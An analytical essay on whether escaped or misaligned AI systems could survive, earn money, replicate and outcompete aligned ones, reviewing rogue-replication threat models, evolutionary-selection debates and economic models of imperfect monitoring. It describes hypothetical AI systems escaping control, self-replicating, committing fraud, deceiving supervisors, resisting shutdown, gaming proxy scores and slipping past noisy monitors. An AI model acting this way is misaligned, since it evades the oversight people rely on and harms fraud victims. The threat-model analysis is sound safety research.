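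AI progress in 2026 has been fast enough that falling behind would be a serious problem for an escaped system. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, to a standard that a paying client would accept. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Fable 5, from the AI company Anthropic, set the new high, and the previous leader, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had scored 4.17 per cent, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports. A rogue copy of Opus 4.6 would have gone from leading on this measure to succeeding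 about a quarter as often as the new leader.

An escaped system could try to keep up by training itself further, but large training runs are hard to hide. It could also hand over its resources to a newer model that someone else had released or stolen, but it could not trust that model to share its aims.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a scenario that branches off from a better-known forecast, *AI 2027*. In early 2027 a much stronger model leaks, and within about a month it has replaced most of the existing rogue AIs. The rogue population grows from about 100,000 to about a million. This would be a bad outcome for the world even though the original rogue systems had been outcompeted.

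### METR's threat model of 2024

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, November 2024) was an early attempt to estimate how far rogue agents could spread. METR found no decisive barrier to a large rogue population. It estimated that rogue agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the takings from one common type of business email fraud. It also thought they could probably acquire substantial computing power even without legal standing.

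The authors disagreed about how large such a population would become, and METR gave the threat lower priority than some others. There are good reasons to doubt that survival would lead to much power. The world might keep rogue agents from getting most AI chips, and might get better at this as manufacturers took more care over who received new ones. An agent that can pay its bills and copy itself would also need to be considerably more capable to threaten a takeover. But AI companies may one day want to slow down for safety, and if they did, a rogue population that kept improving would gain on them.

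The revenue estimate depends heavily on who else is competing for the money. Human criminals can also use AI. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from models they download, and Qu and colleagues cite research on the use of language models for spam, phishing and other deception. A rogue may have an advantage over law-abiding firms because it ignores rules they follow, but it has no such advantage over criminals, many of whom also have legal identities, bank accounts and friends they can meet in person. If thousands of gangs use models only a few months behind the best, 5 per cent of the market could be difficult to win, and the remaining victims will become more careful as fraud increases.

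Defenders are likely to use AI too, whereas a figure based on past fraud reflects what criminals could take from people and firms who had little help from AI in recognising it. In Ånestrand's scenario, AI companies help governments suppress rogue systems, starting with the most harmful. Governments in the scenario can't eliminate them all without closing most data centres, which would cost too much. That order of priorities seems a reasonable guess, and it implies that a rogue that did little visible harm might be left alone for some time.

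Ånestrand's scenario also includes predictions that people can soon check. In it, the first wave of rogue AIs appears in mid-2026 and reaches about 100,000 by November. About 70 per cent focus on earning money, legally and illegally, and spend most of it on more computing power. Another 20 per cent carry out cyberwarfare, 7 per cent have miscellaneous goals and 3 per cent try to cause destruction. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that there were still no fully self-sustaining agents. They saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods in realistic conditions, but thought this was possible in the near term.

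### Obtaining computing power and earning money

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on simplified versions of the tasks involved in self-replication. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time across 11 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to those machines. The institute considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete all the steps in order without being noticed. It had not seen a model try to replicate without prompting.

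The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concluded in February that current systems could not reliably combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. Both judgements predate the newest models and the attack on Hugging Face, so they may understate what agents can now do. But breaking into a company's computers does not show that an agent could support itself for years.

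An agent that supports itself has to earn at least as much as it spends on running its model, renting computers, using other tools, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues give examples that suggest this threshold could be low. One recent system reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a full week, and an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts reportedly earned about $200 in a week. But the two figures concern different systems, and the earnings figure covers only one week and comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder. A website of automated posts can also lose its income as soon as the platform changes its rules.

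The Remote Labor Index gives better evidence on whether an AI could earn money legally. Its 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, so an agent that could complete one in six would have a plausible source of income. It would do better by taking only the kinds of project it was good at. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not show that an AI could do a whole job. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree with them on what they want and get paid.

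The larger problem for a rogue is that well-behaved systems can do the same projects. If thousands of copies of Fable 5 are legally for sale, the price of anything Fable 5 can do will fall towards the cost of the computing power needed to do it. A rogue running the same model could then cover its costs but would have little left to reinvest. It would earn more only if it had an advantage over legal systems, such as using stolen computing power or doing work they refuse.

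Running a business might be more profitable, and several experiments in 2026 tested whether agents can do it. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a simulated shop that buys from suppliers and sells to business customers in other countries. The strongest models more than doubled their capital, but 51 per cent of all runs lost money and only four models kept their starting capital in every trial. The best strategy designed by human experts earned more than twice the best model's average. Some weaker models left money idle, sold at too low a margin or were penalised for breaking trading rules.

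In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) put each of eight models in charge of a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, about $15,900 on average over three runs. A simple set of fixed rules earned about $3,200, and three of the eight models did worse. The most successful downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, earned about $3,600, less than a quarter of what Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned. If that result carried over to real markets, a rogue system running on a model only a few months out of date could still be at a large disadvantage.

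A rogue system would also have to pay for its computing. In the coffee experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 used about $156 of computing to earn a simulated $5,600, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used about $2 to earn $2,500. Because only the computing bills were real, these figures can't show whether either model would make a profit, but they do show that the model with the highest income may not give the best return on computing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same in *AutoVend*, where models managed 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. The ranking changed when they compared returns per dollar of computing, and four of the five models earned less than a set of fixed rules.

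Results with real money have been worse. The start-up Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to open and run a shop in San Francisco. After about four months, the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent of $7,500 a month would account for roughly half of that, and the founders had said they did not expect the shop to make much money. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes an earlier agent-run vending machine at Anthropic's offices that also lost money at first, partly because employees talked the agent into steep discounts.

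These experiments are poor evidence about how much a skilled rogue could make from crime, because the agents were trying to run honest businesses, and a physical shop is an unusual choice for a system that runs on computers. But they do suggest that in mid-2026 even good models could not be relied on to make money year after year, as the fast column of the table requires.

### The cost of being outside the law

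Luna had help that no rogue system could count on. Its owners helped it sign the lease and obtain permits, and the company formally employed and paid the staff, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The company also supplied the bank account and debit card. When a worker asked for an advance on her wages, Luna offered to send the money through a payment app where it had no account.

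Without legal standing, a rogue system cannot enforce a contract. It cannot sue a buyer who refuses to pay the second instalment for its weights, or get its money back if it pays for a year of computing power and the provider closes its account after a month. Ånestrand imagines a provider that discovers its customer is a rogue AI and, instead of reporting it, copies its weights and sells access to them. A legitimate company could sue the provider, while a rogue system can threaten or retaliate only by making itself more conspicuous.

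A rogue also cannot buy ordinary insurance, so it has to keep money in reserve against accidents and seizures. This money earns little, while an insured rival can invest most of its capital. Qu and colleagues expect self-supporting agents to keep such reserves and to have difficulty with ordinary banks because they have no legal identity. Cryptocurrency lets software hold and spend money without a bank, and some sellers of computing power accept it, so a rogue could still trade, but it would find borrowing much harder. A rogue that cannot borrow or attract investors has to grow from its own profits, as in the slower of the two hedge-fund cases.

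A rogue system's greatest handicap may be that it can't build a reputation openly. A freelancer with five hundred satisfied clients can charge more than a newcomer, and an investment manager with a good record attracts other people's savings. A rogue that has to hide what it is can build a record only under a false name, and loses that record whenever someone discovers the deception. It would then have to start again, while its honest rivals kept their clients.

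Illegal work may bring in enough money to offset these disadvantages. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue might find that illegal work brings much higher returns than legal work, but they don't estimate the difference. The growth gap depends on the rogue's return after theft by partners, idle reserves, seizures and lost accounts. Those losses could increase as the rogue grows, since a larger operation needs more suppliers and gives investigators more to find. Some people propose giving AI systems limited legal rights, which would reduce several of these losses.

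A human accomplice could supply a name, a company and a bank account. But the accomplice would want a share of the profits and could betray the rogue system or keep the money, since the accounts would legally belong to the accomplice. A misaligned system that stays inside a firm avoids most of these problems, because it can use the firm's contracts, credit and reputation while its owners pay for the computing power. A patient system that is unlikely to do well after escaping may therefore gain the most influence by staying.

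## Does competition favour ruthless systems? The dispute over natural selection

A misaligned system that stays inside a firm spreads only if people keep using it and copying it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition will push them to do so. His argument is about which systems get copied, and its structure comes from biology.

The biologist Richard Lewontin described three conditions for evolution by natural selection: members of a population differ, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more surviving descendants than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, so software can meet them too. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three because developers build many different systems, later versions inherit much from earlier ones, and firms keep and copy whatever works best. AI systems could also evolve very fast, since software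 can go through many generations in the time humans need for one.

He then describes what competition would do to such a population. Firms and armies give AI systems work because the systems are cheaper and faster than people. Supervisors check the results carefully at first, but stop after months of finding nothing to correct. Instructions become vaguer, until a company that once described each advertisement in detail just asks for a new campaign and gives the system access to a bank account. Companies that hold back from delegating this much lose to their competitors.

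Hendrycks expects some firms to tell their AI systems never to break the law, and less responsible firms to tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. He expects systems with the looser rule to do better, because they have every option the stricter ones have and can also break the law when it is profitable and nobody will notice. He expects systems that deceive their supervisors, gather power and resist being switched off to do better still. In his view, AI systems would eventually design their own successors, and the original developers' intentions would matter less and less. If one developer built an altruistic system, others would build less altruistic ones and outcompete it.

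### The step that matters most

Hendrycks mentions the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies inherit the trait perfectly, the equation is

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

Here *z* is the amount of the trait a system has, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average number of copies. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer.

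Suppose half of all systems are ruthless (*z* = 1) and half are not (*z* = 0). If people make three copies of each ruthless system and two of each of the others, the ruthless share rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one generation. If the numbers are swapped, it falls to 40 per cent. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. They ensure that selection happens but do not determine its direction, so Hendrycks's conclusion depends on the further claim that ruthless systems get copied more.

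His main reason for that claim is that ruthless systems have more options. The proof about noughts and crosses used a similar premise, that an extra move never hurts. But an extra option can hurt in business if other people know about it. An accountant who will falsify the books whenever it is safe has more options than an honest one, but clients who know this will go elsewhere. If they can't tell the two apart, he keeps his clients and can still falsify the books. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where it is hard to tell which systems are ruthless.

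His use of the word "selfish" is also broader than "misaligned". It covers behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends, and his examples include an AI that automates a task and leaves someone without a job. The AI's owner may have wanted that, and it may be legal. Systems that are selfish in this sense could therefore win every market without any of them being misaligned.

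### Breeders and their dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs differ, puppies inherit their parents' traits, and breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Many breeds have become meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses what reproduces.

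They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, while AI models are fully domesticated. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 because their developers decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild. The developers also try to remove systems that deceive or seek power.

AI development differs from biological evolution in other ways. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a new system can inherit from many lineages. Engineers who partly understand what they are doing can also make large changes in a single step. Boudry and Friederich say the most important difference is intelligent choice of which systems survive, because it can reverse what selection favours.

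They apply the same reasoning to markets. Intense competition among airlines has made flying safer because passengers value safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear energy became one of the safest sources of power, although critics had predicted that competing operators would cut corners on safety.

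These examples depend on somebody noticing the harm and penalising the company. An aeroplane crash is hard to hide, and it kills the airline's own customers. By contrast, a customer may be pleased with an AI agent that misleads strangers on their behalf. Boudry and Friederich say that competition improves safety only if consumers, regulators or courts reward safety. They also admit that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has so many uses and engineers understand its workings less well. Still, early breeders produced docile animals without knowing about genes, although their crops sometimes turned poisonous.

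A "domesticated" system is not necessarily safe either. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Boudry (2025) argues in *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language account of the paper, that even hostile states will not want weapons that turn on their makers. This seems right, but an owner who has every reason to reject a system that cheats him may be glad of one that cheats other people for him. Such a system is not misaligned, because it does what its owner wants, but it is not well-behaved either, because it breaks the law. Hendrycks's agent that avoids getting caught is an example if its owner gave it that rule. Markets could favour agents like this while rejecting misaligned ones.

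A misaligned system might also pretend to be docile until its developers had released it. Boudry and Friederich object that this presupposes the selfishness that evolution was supposed to explain. Evolution could explain such deception only if the deception built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

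This is a good answer to the claim that evolution will create selfish systems, but it is less relevant to whether such systems would be outcompeted. Training might still produce a few by accident. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate systems are misaligned and tests catch 8 of them. Selection has then cut misaligned systems from 1 per cent of the candidates to about 0.2 per cent. But the two that remain are the ones the tests could not detect, and if developers copy one of them because it performs well, they also copy its ability to hide.

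Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that if AI systems escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for money and computing power, blind selection could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this "going feral". They add that very intelligent systems might instead plan their own evolution, which would then not be blind. This is not very reassuring, because humans would not be doing the planning.

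### The 2026 exchange

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher revived the debate with *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the same distinction, but Müller and his colleagues think current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

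An old example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. The simulation sets no goal for them, and over many generations parasites appear that exploit other programs. Müller and colleagues think some current methods are getting closer to this. Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests whether the new version is useful. The process also improves the system's ability to write further versions.

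Boudry replied in May 2026. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* points out that success on coding tests that humans chose largely determines which agents in this system have offspring, so the process is breeding, though very fast.

Müller and colleagues had also objected that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for whatever keeps users engaged, and criminals may select for skill at attack. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also came from thousands of independent breeders. The breeders wanted different things, so they produced many different types, and he thinks the same variety of aims makes AI systems less likely to converge on a single selfish type. If a company breeds an AI to be addictive, he blames the company, as one would blame a tobacco company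 for its cigarettes.

He may be right about the blame, but the objection still counts against the hopeful answer. If enough people want systems that deceive others, those systems will spread, whether or not we call the process domestication. Variety among breeders helps only where they want different things, and many of them want profit.

They disagree less about what would happen after an escape. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect attempts at containment to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts this and expects that systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice, but he doubts that they would win. He points out that computer viruses and antivirus programs have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He acknowledges that humans drove several large animals to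 extinction, but those animals had no defenders as clever as the hunters, whereas feral AIs would face domesticated ones. This argument assumes that the domesticated AIs would be about as capable as the feral ones and would oppose them.

A reader of Boudry's essay added that feral dogs, unlike wolves, descend from tame animals and keep many of their traits, so AI systems that escaped might also stay fairly docile. They might at first, but their docility would weaken if selection in the wild went on for long enough.

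### What they still dispute

Both sides now agree that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous and that nobody should release self-replicating agents. They mainly disagree about whether breeders can keep control of a system they are breeding for intelligence. Müller and colleagues say that people select farm animals for traits that do not affect how easy they are to control, such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, but select AI for cognitive ability, which is what allows humans to control other species.

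Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent that runs part of a company has to predict what people, including its supervisors, will do, so getting better at its job may also make it better at avoiding supervision. Boudry's point still holds in that this greater ability doesn't mean the agent will want to avoid supervision.

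In July, the journal published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism and a rejoinder. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says that breeders worked the same way for thousands of years. The comparison is weaker for rare failures, because a developer who misses a flaw may install it in millions of copies at once, while a vicious dog that escapes a breeder's notice may injure one neighbour.

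They also disagree about deception. Boudry regards deceptive output from language models as imitation of the human writing they learned from. Boudry argues that animals gain something by deceiving, whereas fooling people does not affect whether a deployed model is copied, and developers retrain models they catch deceiving. Müller and colleagues think the origin of deception matters less, because it gives a system power over people whether it comes from evolution or from training. Boudry's claim about copying could be false in some markets. If an AI salesman makes more sales by lying and its owner runs more copies of it as a result, lying has increased its fitness, even if the system has no desires.

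The remaining disagreement is about how close the danger is and what to do while nobody knows. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to and copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this behaviour did not evolve but could allow evolution to begin. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, had not seen a model try to replicate unprompted. Müller and colleagues want regulators to act on the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry responds that excessive caution also does harm, and blames it for deaths from fossil-fuel pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power.

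In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest a way to make part of this dispute measurable. They would check whether a system can start new copies of itself, pass on its prompts, memories or code, vary what it passes on, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers, and whether some pressure favours certain variants. An office assistant that rewrites its own instructions and remembers what worked might meet most of these conditions while a person still decided whether to start another copy. Their proposed rules would keep that decision with people, for instance by banning systems from deploying themselves without supervision.

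### Can competition drive out aligned managers?

Well-behaved systems might also be outcompeted even if no feral system appears. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which companies gradually replace their managers with AI. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade with one another so quickly that they no longer need anyone else. They expand until they have used up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live. Critch believes that companies that only try to acquire more resources tend to beat those that also pursue another goal, such as people having good relationships with their children.

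Christiano asked him which decision an aligned manager would get wrong. An aligned firm can automate and invest as much as its rivals, then spend the proceeds on whatever its shareholders want. If food and oxygen were running short, aligned managers would work as hard to secure them as they do to secure electricity. He thinks preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time.

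Whether he is right depends on the kind of cost. Suppose two firms each earn 30 per cent a year on their wealth, and one also spends a fixed sum each year on supporting people, equal to 10 per cent of its starting wealth. It could set aside a third of that wealth and fund the spending from the returns forever, because 30 per cent of a third is 10 per cent. The other two-thirds would grow at the same rate as its rival's wealth. The firm would end up a third smaller than its rival, but would not fall further behind in proportion.

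Critch agrees that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny. He is more concerned about the effect of supervision during a fast race. In his story, the board at first meets its AI chief executive regularly to make sure that it is serving the owners. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first, even though the AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. This kind of slowdown does not shrink as the firm grows. If supervision cuts growth from 30 per cent a year to 20, a firm that starts level with an unsupervised rival will be half its size in under nine years and will continue to fall behind.

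Christiano also asked why nobody would see this coming. He argued that an aligned chief executive could explain the problem to its board, and the firms could agree to slow down together. Critch answered that the boards might all want the others to stop and still fail to agree, partly because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Fishing crews can likewise know that the fish are running out and keep fishing, since a crew that stopped alone would only leave more for the others. Christiano was not persuaded, because he thought the AI systems in the story could do something much better for their owners and would know it.

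They also used the word "aligned" differently. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns that small losses multiply. A system that keeps 99.99 per cent of its alignment at each step has about 37 per cent left after 10,000 steps and almost none after a million. This assumes that nobody corrects the losses as they accumulate, but regular board meetings would be meant to correct them. Another participant questioned whether firms serve their shareholders even now, since a company can raise its share price by polluting the water its shareholders drink.

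The dispute therefore depends on how much supervision slows a company down and whether rivals can make an agreement they trust. Critch thinks a researcher can now reduce the risk more by studying how companies and countries bargain than by making alignment less burdensome. He admits that better alignment methods would also help in his scenario, because companies would be less tempted to skimp on safety.

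### A contest among few types

An online essay from 2026 questions whether the contest that Hendrycks fears is taking place at all. Its author accepts that ruthless agents would probably win, and humanity would be doomed, if many highly intelligent agents were picked at random from all possible designs and left to fight for scarce resources. But developers are exploring only a tiny fraction of those designs. Training a leading model is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, and they build on what they already have. Smaller developers tend to imitate the leaders or train their models on the leaders' output. The first system much more intelligent than humans will therefore probably be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT.

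If this is right, Lewontin's condition of variation holds only weakly for the most capable systems, and a ruthless design cannot win if nobody builds it. This lack of variety becomes dangerous if the few existing lineages share a flaw, because there may be no capable rival without it. The essay acknowledges that developers could fail to align the first such system, and that people could create the open contest by releasing agents onto the internet or giving them capital.

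It is also much easier to vary agents than models, because anyone can change an agent's instructions, memory or tools without training a new model, and a virus-like prompt could spread from one copy of an agent to another. An experiment with evolving prompts, described later, tests how selection affects agents that vary in this way.

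## Market models: when buyers cannot tell good systems from bad

Customers can select AI systems only for traits they notice. A company that pays for an AI agent sees the bills, the finished work and perhaps some record of how the agent did it, and decides on that basis whether to buy more. Economists have built several models of such markets. Their results differ on how well competition restrains misaligned systems, mainly because their assumptions differ about what buyers know and what they can do about it.

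### Machines that copy themselves

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) imagine an economy in which machines make both consumption goods for people and more machines. Unlike the ruthless systems Hendrycks fears, these machines don't attack or deceive anyone. The only danger is that some of them copy themselves too much.

Production uses the machines up, so each generation has to build the next. A machine's software determines how it divides its output. A machine of type *h* first makes *h* copies of itself, software included, and then uses its remaining capacity to make consumption goods. People own the firms and decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug one. Ely and Szentes regard this as a best case for humans.

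Suppose there are 1,000 units of electricity, and a machine that receives *e* units makes 4*e*/(1 + *e*) units of output. People do best with 1,000 machines that use one unit of electricity each. Each machine makes two units, one of which has to go to replacing the machine, and people consume the other. If 3,000 machines share the same electricity, each makes only one unit, which has to go to its own replacement, so people get nothing.

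The efficient type is therefore *h* = 1. A copying error might produce a few mutants with *h* = 1.01, which on average make 1.01 copies and 0.99 units of consumption goods. Ely and Szentes test whether such mutants can spread through the efficient economy, under three assumptions about what buyers can observe. The January 2024 version of their paper contains full proofs, and they had revised it by December 2025, according to Pinter's references.

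If buyers can tell exactly which type a machine is, each type has its own price. In the example, an efficient machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of consumption goods each cost 1. A firm that uses an efficient machine pays 2 for the machine and its electricity, and earns 2 from one unit of consumption goods and one new machine. If mutants sell for nothing, a firm that uses one would still pay 1 for electricity but earn only 0.99, because the mutant's copies would be worthless too. Firms therefore don't run mutants, and the type dies out.

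Transparency makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If buyers paid 1 for a mutant, a firm that owned one would earn 0.99 + 1.01 = 2 and break even. It would then run the mutant like any other machine, and mutants would increase by 1 per cent each generation. Ely and Szentes prove only that some efficient market is stable when machines are transparent, and they describe another efficient market that is unstable. In the example, however, a buyer would lose money on a mutant at any price between 0 and 1, so once the price slips below 1, it can fall all the way to zero.

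If buyers cannot tell the types apart at all, every machine sells at the same price and gets the same electricity, so mutants that make more copies outgrow the rest. Only the economy with 3,000 machines and no human consumption is stable. No mutant can invade it, because a machine with so little electricity cannot make more than one copy, whatever its software.

### Why slightly imperfect monitoring fails

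Most real buyers have only partial information about a system. Ely and Szentes therefore suppose that buyers see the number of copies a machine makes plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. They find that the efficient market is unstable however small *a* is, and that the only stable economy is again the one in which people consume nothing.

Suppose an inspector checks a baker's one-kilogram loaves on a scale that can be wrong by up to 100 grams. An honest loaf can give any reading from 900 to 1,100 grams, so to avoid fining an honest baker, the inspector can issue fines only for readings below 900. A baker who leaves 10 grams out of every loaf saves flour every time, but the inspector catches him only when the scale reads more than 90 grams too low.

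The same reasoning applies to the machines. If every machine is efficient, readings fall between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*, and buyers have no reason to pay less for one reading in that range than for another. A mutant of type *h* therefore passes as normal as long as the error is no greater than 1 + *a* − *h*. Write *G*(*x*) for the probability that the error is at most *x*. To be as hard on the mutant as possible, suppose that firms destroy all its copies whenever the reading is too high. It still leaves, on average, at least

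*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

copies that the market treats as normal. If this exceeds 1 for some *h*, mutants of that type spread, because an efficient machine leaves exactly one copy.

At *h* = 1 the expression equals 1, since the error is never greater than *a*. The question is whether it rises or falls as *h* increases slightly. Its slope is

*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* × *g*(1 + *a* − *h*),

where *g* is the density of the error, which measures how likely errors of each size are. At *h* = 1 the slope is 1 − *g*(*a*). Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous, so it has to fall to zero at the edge of the range, and the slope is 1. A slightly greedier machine therefore always leaves more than one copy. The extra copies increase in proportion to the size of the fault, while the risk of detection at first increases much more slowly.

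Suppose that *a* is 0.1 and that the density of errors is a triangle with its peak at zero. A mutant with *h* = 1.01 gets caught only if the error exceeds 0.09, which happens once in 200 times. It leaves at least 1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005 normal-looking copies, so it spreads.

The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. The following figures are from a separate calculation, not the paper. They compare triangular errors with uniform ones, where every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely.

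| Copies made (*h*) | Minimum passing as normal, triangular errors | Minimum passing as normal, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 1.004 | 0.98 |
| 1.01 | 1.005 | 0.96 |
| 1.02 | 0.9996 | 0.92 |
| 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With uniform errors, buyers catch the mutant with *h* = 1.01 one time in 20. It leaves at least 1.01 × 0.95 = 0.96 copies, which is less than 1, so the proof no longer works. This doesn't show that the efficient market is stable, because the formula gives only a minimum and buyers might treat suspicious machines less harshly than it assumes. If they refused every machine with a reading above 1.1, these mutants would die out. The proof requires only that the error density fall below 1 at the edge, not that it reach zero. Uniform errors meet that condition when *a* is greater than 0.5, so very poor monitoring would fail with either shape of error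 distribution.

In a single noisy measurement, large errors are usually rarer than small ones, as Ely and Szentes assume. But if well-behaved systems never break a particular rule, one recorded breach is enough to identify an offender. Small offences aren't worthwhile if the chance of detecting each breach is large compared with the gain from it. This is a reason to give AI agents some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on copying themselves to unauthorised computers, as well as scores for general good conduct.

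The table also shows that the subtle mutants are the ones to worry about. With triangular errors, the proof guarantees success only to machines that make less than about 2 per cent too many copies. Under the harshest treatment, their greatest advantage is about 0.5 per cent per generation. At that rate, a type that started as one machine in a million would take about 2,800 generations to reach half the population, even if its advantage never shrank. That is under eight years if machines reproduce daily and about 2,800 years if they reproduce annually.

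Better monitoring slows the process further. If *a* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the greatest guaranteed advantage falls about a hundredfold, to 0.005 per cent, and the same spread takes more than 270,000 generations. The theorem is correct that imperfect monitoring always fails eventually, but a fairly accurate market might delay that failure for longer than anyone needs. Less severe buyers would give the mutants a larger advantage, and the mutants would spread faster.

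Two other assumptions make the result bleaker than it would be for today's AI products. Buyers in the market model judge each machine by a single reading, whereas thousands of real customers use copies of the same AI model and can pool their readings. If they averaged the readings from 10,000 copies, the typical error would shrink from about 0.04 to 0.0004, and an excess of 0.01 would be obvious. The market model also assumes that the software can't be repaired, but real developers can retrain or replace an AI model. Pooling readings and repairing the software both require the fault to show up in the readings.

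### Prices as a restraint on a misaligned agent

The agents' aims never change in Pinter's model, so any restraint on their behavior has to come from prices. The firms know these aims but can't control how an agent uses the computing capacity they give it.

An agent with capacity *A* devotes *b* of it to an unauthorised task and the remaining *a* = *A* − *b* to the firm's work. It values the firm's profit, perhaps because revenue pays for its computing budget, but it also values a "proxy score", such as the credit for passing tests. It divides its capacity so that

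*m* × Πₐ = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*).

The left side is what the agent gains from a little more useful work. Πₐ is the extra profit from that work, and *m* is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits the whole economy. The right side is what the agent gains from a little more of the unauthorised task. *ψ* is the weight the agent puts on the proxy score, and *b*₀ controls how quickly the gain from further diversion shrinks. The agent diverts capacity until another unit would be worth the same to it in useful work as in the unauthorised task.

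This lets price changes limit how much capacity the agents divert. If the agents all divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees at the old wage. The supply of labour is fixed, so the wage falls until everyone has a job again. Total output and profits are lower than before, but one more unit of honest work now adds more profit, because labour is cheaper and useful AI is scarcer. This draws some capacity back to honest work. Pinter calls this the price-discipline channel.

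This works without anyone having to detect anything, but only if the agent cares about profit. An agent that valued only its proxy score would divert everything even if wages fell.

Pinter models AI taking over more jobs by cutting the share of tasks that require labour from 65 to 55 per cent while holding AI capacity fixed. Diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of capacity. Price discipline weakens, since it seems to depend on human workers, but useful AI work becomes more rewarding, and this more than offsets the loss. If firms responded by installing more AI, the extra capacity could cancel the improvement.

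Pinter calls the opposing force aggregate-risk feedback. Diversion by one firm's agents can harm others, and he supposes that the probability of an economy-wide loss rises with total diversion. Such a loss would destroy part of every firm's income but would not affect the agents' proxy scores. For example, a coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later destroys the income from the software. As the danger grows, honest work is worth less to the agents, so they divert more, which increases the danger further. The feedback disappears if a loss reduces the proxy score by the same proportion as profits.

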